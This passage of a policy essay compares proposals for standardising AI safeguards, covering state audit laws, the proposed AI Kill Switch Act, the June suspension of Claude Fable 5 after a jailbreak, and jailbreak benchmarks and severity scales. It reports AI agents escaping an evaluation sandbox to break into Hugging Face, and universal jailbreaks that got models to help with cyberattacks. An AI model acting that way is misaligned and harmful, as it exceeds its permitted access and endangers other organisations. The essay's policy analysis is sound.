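The tiers don't specify which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI promises to match its measures to the model's abilities and not to deploy it if the remaining risk is unacceptable. But the framework doesn't set a maximum miss rate or a minimum budget that an attacker should need to get past the safeguards. An outsider could check that OpenAI had assessed a model and written down its reasons, but would have little basis for concluding that the safeguards were too weak.

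OpenAI also does most of the checking. It "may" consult outside experts, and it reviews the framework at least once a year. Its legal department oversees updates, and two boards see the important changes.

The framework states that model execution is "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning models have limited access to outside networks. This may still have been accurate about six weeks later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because they had started in such a sandbox. For an audit to be useful, auditors would have to try to break out of the sandbox as well as confirm that it exists.

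### Federal promises and proposals

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and not legally binding. Its main elements concern who oversees a company, and having an auditor doesn't define what the company's safeguards must achieve.

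The federal government also has a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of 2 June. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Keeping it confidential may protect sensitive test details, but auditors and buyers can't adopt criteria they haven't seen.

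The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, comes closer to prescribing a technical design. It would require companies to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users and shut the model down, but they could choose how to build these controls. The bill would generally apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

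After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that this might start with limiting access or disabling one ability. Officials could then inspect the company to confirm that it had obeyed. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Checking whether a model has stopped is easier than checking whether it is safe enough, but the bill still leaves important criteria open. A company would have to act "as soon as practicable", with no limit in minutes or hours, so the bill wouldn't require anything as fast as OpenAI's 35-second Control Room. The department would also have 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting a model down, so companies could face the duty before they had the guidance.

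The bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July breach of Hugging Face began in an evaluation, so it might not have counted as an incident. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left the controlled environment, but clearer wording would make that argument unnecessary.

For now, companies decide for themselves when to pause. Grande (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately repeated their calls for tighter guardrails and pointed to their companies' voluntary pauses. SB 53 could make some pauses compulsory, but only if the developer has promised them in its published plan.

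### Required audits without a pass mark

Illinois went further than California and New York in July 2026, when SB 315 became law. From 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, contains sensible protections for audits. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The developer must publish the report, with any necessary redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

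The criteria are much weaker. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and determine whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law. Financial auditors have established rules for conducting an audit and separate accounting rules for what a company's figures should show. There is no agreed equivalent of either for AI safeguards.

Suppose a developer commits in its plan to testing its biology filter before every release. The developer runs the test, finds that the filter misses 30% of harmful requests, judges the risk acceptable and releases the model. If the plan sets no maximum miss rate, an auditor could conclude that the developer has followed it. A competitor whose filter misses 2% would get the same result. The audit would still be useful for catching a company that skipped its tests or misreported them, but it wouldn't establish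 that the filter was good enough.

The reporting duty in the Senate's text is also narrow. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents that hacked another company without hurting anyone might not trigger the 72-hour deadline.

Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Illinois law, according to Wilson Sonsini. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million, rising to $3 million. The state can accept compliance with federal rules or guidance in place of its own law. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the federal requirements would have to be at least substantially equivalent to Illinois's own,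 including on independent audits. A federal guidance document could gain legal force this way, but a purely voluntary one probably wouldn't qualify.

California has focused on who may do the auditing. Under SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for approving "independent verification organizations". Organizations that apply propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency considers their expertise and independence. Developers don't have to hire an approved organization.

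An earlier version would have had a commission write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Amendments on 24 August removed both, leaving a system for choosing auditors but no state-written standards for them to use. Working groups of safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will still help identify standards, so criteria may yet emerge.

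The Business Software Alliance objected that the law doesn't require auditors to have minimum experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. It would prefer California to rely on international standards. The objection is fair, although some of the group's members could face these audits. Relying on international standards wouldn't fix the problem soon, because those now available mostly cover management and the test methods are still in draft.

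AB 1405, signed the same day, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors may not carry out the audits the law covers. The law also sets rules on conflicts of interest and lets people report misconduct, but these provisions do not specify how strong a safeguard should be.

Auditors can find it hard to be independent of the companies they audit. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. METR also used a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. Neither fact means that METR's findings were biased, but few outside organisations could have paid for the work themselves. California will have to decide whether such help conflicts with SB 813's criterion that an auditor have no "operational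 or management dependence" on the company.

Other governments are considering similar systems. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the government license auditors for large developers, and a Virginia law that orders a study of the idea.

| Measure | What it prescribes | Who checks | Against what criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | A result: acceptable risk | Company; outside evaluators in most cases; Commission | Company's own risk criteria, which the Commission can challenge |
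| California SB 53 | A published plan that the developer must follow | State; no required audit | The law's list of topics and the developer's plan |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | A published plan | State; no required audit | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | A published plan and, from 2028, a yearly audit | Independent auditor; Attorney General | The law's duties and the developer's plan |
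| California SB 813 | No safeguards; a system for approving auditors | Approved auditors, if a company hires one | Auditors' own methods; state criteria for approving them due by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No safeguards; registration and conduct of auditors | State agency | Rules on independence and conduct |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Ability to restrict and stop a model | Homeland Security | Whether the company can do so; details left to later rules |
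| White House accord (voluntary) | Internal controls and oversight | External auditor and board committee | No legally binding criteria |

An Illinois auditor who wants a more definite standard in 2028 could use FAR.AI's minimum standard or set a pass mark on BioTIER, but the developer could reply that the law requires neither. If the developer's own plan included a measurable limit, the auditor could hold the developer to it. Internal use would be harder to audit. Illinois requires the plan to cover it, but the published drafts set no minimum for containing an unreleased model.

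## Arguments for and against standardising safeguards

Supporters of standards want to solve problems such as an Illinois auditor having no pass mark to apply. Critics worry that a poor standard could spread one company's mistakes or reward developers for passing a test without making their models safer. Much of the disagreement depends on what the standard would specify. For instance, an objection to requiring a particular filter design has little bearing on a common format for reporting miss rates.

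### Misusers can choose the weakest model

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI argues for a minimum standard because an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. It estimates that someone willing to use any of the four models it compared could find a universal jailbreak for about $58, the cost for Grok 4.5. That figure wouldn't change if Anthropic and OpenAI made their models a hundred times harder to break, but it would rise about 245-fold if the developers of Grok and Gemini matched them.

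Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at the AI Security Institute, found that differences in general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Within six months, the time some models could withstand attack rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours, an increase Davies attributes to engineering investment. Anka Reuel, a Stanford computer scientist quoted in Knight's AI Lab newsletter, thinks the measures Anthropic and OpenAI use should be the default for every model.

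However, a minimum standard affects only the developers who accept it or have to obey it. "One set of responsible players will put in guardrails, another set won't," says Jeff Crume, an engineer quoted in IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* The article cites GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as an example of a powerful model without guardrails. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. If an open-weight model can already do what an attacker needs, stricter rules for closed models won't make the attack harder.

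A minimum is therefore most useful for abilities that open models don't have yet, and closed models may keep that lead for only months. A minimum would also hinder people who lack the hardware or skill to run a large model themselves. This is a good reason to require a minimum result from the most capable models, but not a common design, because an attacker cares whether a safeguard works, not how the developer built it.

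### Comparable tests and training to the test

Developers usually compare a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. As FAR.AI points out, this can show that a model has improved but not how it compares with competitors' models. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the group's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says there is "remarkably little independent, systematic evidence" on how safeguards perform against realistic misuse. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* calls for standard biological tests for the same reason.

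Published comparisons may influence developers without a legal requirement. Gray Swan runs a public tracker with 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that prompt injection attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.3% of cases against the best model and 94.3% against the worst. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". A company choosing a model for its customer service agent can already use these figures.

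The main objection to a standard test is that developers will train to it. A model can learn to refuse a benchmark's prompts, or others very like them, while remaining just as easy to misuse in other ways. Scale AI's safeguard benchmark, *Fortress*, has more than 1,010 harmful prompts written by experts, and the company has made 500 public and keeps others private to reduce this problem. *Fortress* also pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless one, so a developer that improves its score by making its model refuse more of everything will do worse on the harmless prompts.

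Private prompts can also help reveal whether a model was tuned to the public ones. Suppose a benchmark has 500 public prompts and 500 private ones of equal difficulty. A model that blocks 95% of the public prompts and 85% of the private ones was probably tuned to the public set, because a gap that large would hardly ever arise by chance. A gap of three percentage points could easily be due to chance.

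But outsiders can't check a private test. MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, wants the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark to be code that others can audit and rerun. It also plans to revise its attack categories as new ones appear, while keeping results comparable over time. These aims partly conflict, since developers can train on any attack that outsiders can reproduce, and each revision makes old scores harder to compare with new ones. A trusted evaluator could reduce both problems by holding some attacks back and, whenever the test changes, running the old and new versions of it on the same models.

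Training against a test can also be useful. Timm and colleagues suggest that developers could use FAR.AI's method to generate millions of attacks and use the results to improve their safeguards. If this made a model resistant to the whole class of attacks, the test would have served its purpose, but passing it still wouldn't prove the model secure. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI's search had found none for that model.

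### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Supporters of standards also argue that governments will improvise without them, and their main example is from June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. SecureBio cites reports that the Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

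Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models it tested could write the same code. It called the bypass minor and said nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

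Less is known about the government's reasoning. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. S&P Global reports that Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler later told members of Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, handled such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the original and revised safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear why the original safeguards justified a suspension, but the government may have had information it did not share.

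The department allowed some US organisations to use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Fable returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding. *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

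The order also affected a competitor, OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request. OpenAI said that such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). SecureBio adds that the Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose its restrictions.

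Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* that Anthropic warned that suspending models over a flaw this narrow would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government treated every company the same way. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning is plausible. Davies's team had jailbroken every system it tested, so a rule against any bypass would leave no model on the market.

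### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The model for it is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software. In Anthropic's draft, assessors score a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools already available?
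- How many different harmful tasks does it work on?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker find or obtain the technique?

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can't lower the result, but they can raise it if the formula understates the danger. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, the scoring stops at 0.

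By Anthropic's account of the June bypass, the jailbreak would have scored 0 on the scale, because weaker models could do the same work. A government official using the scale with the same evidence would have had to explain why suspension was still necessary. However, the company whose product was suspended helped write the scale, which would probably have cleared that product. An independent body would therefore need to decide which existing tools to compare a jailbreak with, and do the scoring.

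When a jailbreak's severity is measured against existing tools, its score falls as those tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would score 0 today. The method makes sense for judging the danger that one jailbreak adds. But it also means that when a developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards, similar jailbreaks of other developers' models get lower severity scores, even though the total danger has grown.

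The Frontier Model Forum published its own version in November 2026. The Tom's Hardware article *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four similar ratings, each from 0 to 3, which combine into an overall rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

A severity scale standardises terms and a method of assessment, not safeguards. It would help officials and developers discuss a new jailbreak, but Tech Policy Press argues that the important new development in June was the legal instrument the government used and the precedent it set. A scale doesn't limit the government's power to use that instrument. SecureBio accepts that even with good tests, policymakers would have to decide who can declare that a model has crossed a threshold and what should happen next.

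### Promises under competition

Anthropic's safety policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. A new version took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change illustrates a problem with promises that bind only one company. A developer that pauses alone loses time and customers, while its competitors may go on to build an equally dangerous model. If every developer had to meet the same minimum standard before continuing, none would lose its position by complying. In its June post about Fable 5, Anthropic called for a voluntary industry standard, followed by strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier model developers.

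Events later in 2026 weaken this argument a little, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work without a legal order. But they did so after their agents had broken into other organisations, and OpenAI's pauses in training lasted only weeks. Holding back a finished product for months while a competitor sells one is much harder, and a short pause after an embarrassing incident is poor evidence that a company would do it.

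A voluntary standard would have the same weakness as a voluntary promise, since companies could leave it or agree to relax it. Competition is therefore an argument for a minimum standard, or for a compulsory process for deciding when to stop, only if someone can enforce it. Even then, developers in countries without the rule could continue.

### Shared designs and shared failures

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that hire from the same group of applicants and shows that they can make worse hires overall if they all switch to one algorithm, even when it is more accurate than each firm's own method. Firms that share a ranking all repeat its mistakes, whereas firms that judge independently may spot good applicants whom others overlook.

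In safeguards, the effect of similarity depends on where it occurs. Within one product, it weakens protection by making common-cause failures more likely. Between companies, the result is less obvious. Take four companies whose filters each miss 2% of harmful requests and wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate ones:

| | Same filter at all four companies | Four independent filters |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that get past at least one filter | 2% | About 7.8% |
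| Legitimate requests that all four refuse | 1% | 1 in 100 million |

If four companies use different filters, someone who tries a harmful request at all of them is more likely to succeed than if the companies share one filter, because the request has four separate chances to get through. But a shared filter is worse for legitimate users. If it wrongly blocks a toxicologist's question, the toxicologist can't get an answer from any of the companies, much like a job applicant whom every firm rejects for the same reason.

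These figures describe individual requests and leave out the search for a universal jailbreak. If one filter protected every major model, attackers would have reason to spend more on defeating it, because one success would work on all of them. Developers could share a fix just as widely, but until it was ready, customers would have no unaffected product to switch to.

The risk of monoculture also depends on what a reference architecture specifies. SAGE leaves the choice of classifier open, so companies that adopted it would share the rules connecting the parts more than the classifiers' mistakes. If they all bought the same classifier, they would also share its mistakes. Even without a standard, language models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

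Standardising tests and reporting formats leaves developers free to build different safeguards. Those safeguards can still end up with similar weaknesses if every company concentrates on the same benchmark and neglects the dangers it omits. Regularly changing the unpublished part of the benchmark would help reduce this risk.

### Whether publishing a design helps attackers

Attackers could use a published standard to learn what safeguards to expect. The usual reply comes from cryptography, where Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, as long as the key stays secret. Outside critics can then examine a public design and point out flaws that only an attacker might otherwise discover.

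Classifiers fit this principle only partly. A modern cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a wrong guess gives no clue to the right one. A classifier has no such key, and although its weights, training examples and threshold may be secret, anyone with an account can send it requests and learn something from what it blocks. Harmful inputs that it misses may also be fairly common. In FAR.AI's tests, about 6% of random attack variants worked against Grok 4.5. Retraining a classifier can take weeks, while replacing a cipher's key is quick.

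Kerckhoffs's warning against depending on a secret design still applies, because attackers can learn about a filter by using it. But publishing everything isn't safe either, because an attacker with a copy of the classifier's weights could test attacks as often as they liked without the developer noticing and closing their account.

Developers can publish some parts without publishing others. In July 2026, Anthropic released a detailed list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and shouldn't block. It sorts requests into four categories:

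| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a network by breaking into it | Block, until the company can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Harmless | Debugging; analysing logs | Allow |

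The list lets a security engineer see whether a refusal was a mistake or company policy, and lets critics dispute which requests the company chose to refuse. It tells attackers little they couldn't guess. A standard could require companies to publish this kind of policy and a description of the safeguard layers, but to share thresholds, test prompts and successful attacks only with evaluators. The concern about helping attackers is therefore a stronger argument against publishing a complete test than against publishing an architecture.

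### The speed of formal standards

Between May and November 2026, while the European draft prEN 18228 was out for comment, Anthropic released Fable 5, withdrew it, restored it with a new classifier and launched Fable 5.1. A formal standard that prescribed particular filters could be out of date by the time it was published.

O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, who argued for AI safety standards before the EU adopted its AI Act, accept that standards bodies are slow and bureaucratic. They add that governments are often slower, and that a standard is easier to update than a law. They suggest creating a body dedicated to advanced AI that could start and revise standards very quickly. They explain that in the US a practice usually begins in informal networks of experts, becomes a standard through a private body and may then enter the law by reference.

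Sophie Cunningham, a threat analyst at IBM, doubts that even a fast process could keep up. She told IBM's podcast that writing standards is "a bit of a whack-a-mole", because nobody can anticipate everything an attacker will try. This is a serious problem for a standard that lists attacks or defences, but it matters less for terminology, reporting rules and duties such as retesting after each change, which remain useful as attacks evolve.

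The speed of change also makes tests hard to write into law. If a law requires version 1.0 of a test, companies may have to meet an obsolete requirement. If it requires the latest version, the private group that maintains the test can change companies' legal duties without a vote. A government could avoid both problems by having a public agency approve each new version within a fixed period.

Another limitation is that standards usually spread practices the leading companies have already developed, as the researcher Cihon pointed out when commenting on the proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues. A standard is therefore a good way to bring weaker developers up to the level of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it probably won't solve problems that those two haven't solved.

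### Cost and control over the rules

Good safeguards need people as well as computing. In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A small developer could not do this, so a demanding standard might leave the market to a few large companies.

A standard can also reduce costs. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that it saves newcomers some of the work of discovering good practice, and that specialists who learn one standard can help many companies. FAR.AI's minimum relies on publicly described defences, but building a working filter with good training data costs much more than getting a description of one, so small companies would probably need shared tools or test data as well. Companies may also have to pay to read the standard, since many formal standards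 cost hundreds of dollars each.

Large companies are also more likely to write the rules. O'Keefe and colleagues warn of industry capture, because company employees are heavily represented in standards bodies. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accuses Anthropic of "not-so-quietly bidding" for that role, although it agrees that the June jailbreak was minor. Developers with strong safeguards benefit from a rule that their competitors fail. That is a reason to let independent researchers choose the pass mark and to publish any objections, although the rule may still be right and few others have as much practical experience as these developers.

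The downsides of a standard are hardest to weigh for open-weight models. None of the open-weight models tested refused even half of BioTIER's dangerous prompts, so a high pass mark would exclude them all. Their developers can't fix this by adding a filter, because users can leave it out. Excluding less capable models would sacrifice the benefits of openness for little protection.

A standard could avoid much of this loss by applying only to models above a set level of dangerous ability and making companies that host an open model responsible for its filters. Neither rule would stop someone from running a downloaded model at home without filters. A standard for filters also can't settle whether publishing the weights of the most dangerous models should be allowed at all.

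### What other industries show

Both sides compare AI with industries that already have strong standards. Standards tend to work best when the threat is stable, people can recognise and measure failures, outsiders can examine the design, and companies report what goes wrong. AI safeguards meet these conditions only in part:

| Field | Threat | Measure of failure | Outside scrutiny | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
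| Public encryption | Attack methods improve, but the cipher stays the same | An attack that takes less work than trying every key | Very high | Researchers publish attacks |
| Aviation | Mostly faults, weather and human error | Accidents and equipment failures per flight hour | Regulators and independent investigators | Compulsory for accidents; confidential schemes for lesser events |
| Payment cards | Criminals who adapt | Stolen card data and fraud | Approved assessors | Merchants report breaches to banks and card companies |
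| Industrial functional safety | Mostly equipment faults and design errors | Dangerous failures per hour or per demand | Certifiers | Varies by industry |
| AI safeguards | Attackers adapt and models change within months | Testers use different definitions; much misuse goes unseen | Limited | Legal duties cover few incidents |

Despite the argument about monoculture, people can reasonably share a design that has survived years of public scrutiny. Much of the world relies on one cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard. The US standards agency NIST invited proposals in 1997, received 15 acceptable candidates and let cryptographers attack them in public for years before it published the standard in 2001. No one has since found a practical way to break the full cipher. No AI filter has a comparable record, so the cipher's success is a better argument for public contests between filters than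 for choosing one of them now.

Timm and colleagues want AI systems to have several failsafes, just as an aircraft can land after losing an engine. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to be no more likely than about one in a billion per flight hour. Engineers show that a design meets this standard by combining the known failure rates of its parts and checking that no single fault would be catastrophic, rather than by testing an aircraft for billions of hours. AI developers don't have such failure data, and their safeguards have to withstand attackers as well as accidents.

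Aviation also shows how a mature system can fail. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. The US regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. Independent investigators publicly established the causes of the crashes. AI has no equivalent investigators. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI decided which dates outside researchers could examine.

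Payment-card security faces the opponents most like those of AI safeguards, because criminals adapt to each new defence. The major card companies agreed on a common standard in 2004 and have revised it repeatedly. They and their banks enforce it through contracts and can fine a shop or stop it taking cards. Compliance hasn't prevented every breach. Assessors certified the American retailer Target in September 2013, and thieves stole about 40 million of its customers' card numbers later that year. A certificate records an assessment on one date, which is an even greater weakness for AI models because they change so often.

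No single group in AI has the card companies' power, but cloud platforms and large buyers have some of it. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys. FAR.AI also suggests that public buyers could require its minimum standard.

The international functional safety standard IEC 61508 sets four levels of reliability for equipment such as the automatic shutdown system in a chemical plant. At the lowest level, a protective system that rarely has to act may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed. That range is a misleading benchmark for an AI filter that misses 5% of harmful requests, because attackers can search for requests that get past the filter, whereas nobody is searching for the cases in which the shutdown system fails.

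Two parts of IEC 61508 would carry over better. Designers have to account for common-cause failures when they claim that components back one another up. The standard also relies on careful development and checking instead of a failure rate for the code, because software faults don't occur at random. An AI standard could adopt both rules without waiting for better ways to measure attacks.

### Proposals between the extremes

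Some proposals would standardise tests and reporting but leave the design of safeguards to developers. GovAI's recommendations and STREAM take this approach, and SecureBio wants standard tests with independent evaluators who have meaningful access to the models. SecureBio would also offer some protection from lawsuits to developers that submit their models and fix the problems found. Standardising only tests and reporting would avoid most of the risk of a shared design and make results easier to compare. It wouldn't keep a weakly protected model off the market, though a bad published score might discourage customers.

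Management rules alone would be even weaker, because Koch warns that a company can satisfy them without having meaningful controls on its agents. A process standard therefore needs to include tests of the working product.

FAR.AI goes further by proposing a minimum that it will revise as attacks and defences change. Reuel takes a similar position, that the best companies' safeguards should be the default. To keep the minimum from becoming outdated, each version could expire on a fixed date unless its publisher renews it. The minimum should also limit false refusals, which version 1.0 doesn't do. Some developers might stop improving once they pass, so evaluators should publish the full scores, not just a list of models that passed.

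A third approach would require layers to fail differently. Dung and Mai's preference for techniques with different weaknesses supports this, as does Timm and colleagues' recommendation to use independent filters on requests and answers. A rule could require different base models or suppliers, but two suppliers may use the same training data, so measuring whether the layers fail differently would be more reliable. The developer would report how many harmful test requests got past every layer and how many would be expected to if the layers were independent. Developers would not need to share a common design, and an auditor could repeat the test with new requests.

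These proposals can work together, but their order matters. A regulator that sets a pass mark before companies report comparable results has little basis for choosing 90%, 95% or 99%. It might pick a mark that every model already meets, or one that developers can reach only by refusing many ordinary biology questions. A year of common reporting on both kinds of mistake would show what the best safeguards can achieve and how much they hinder legitimate users. Weakly protected models would stay on sale in the meantime, so a regulator could require defences against well-known attacks during that year and set the stricter marks afterwards.
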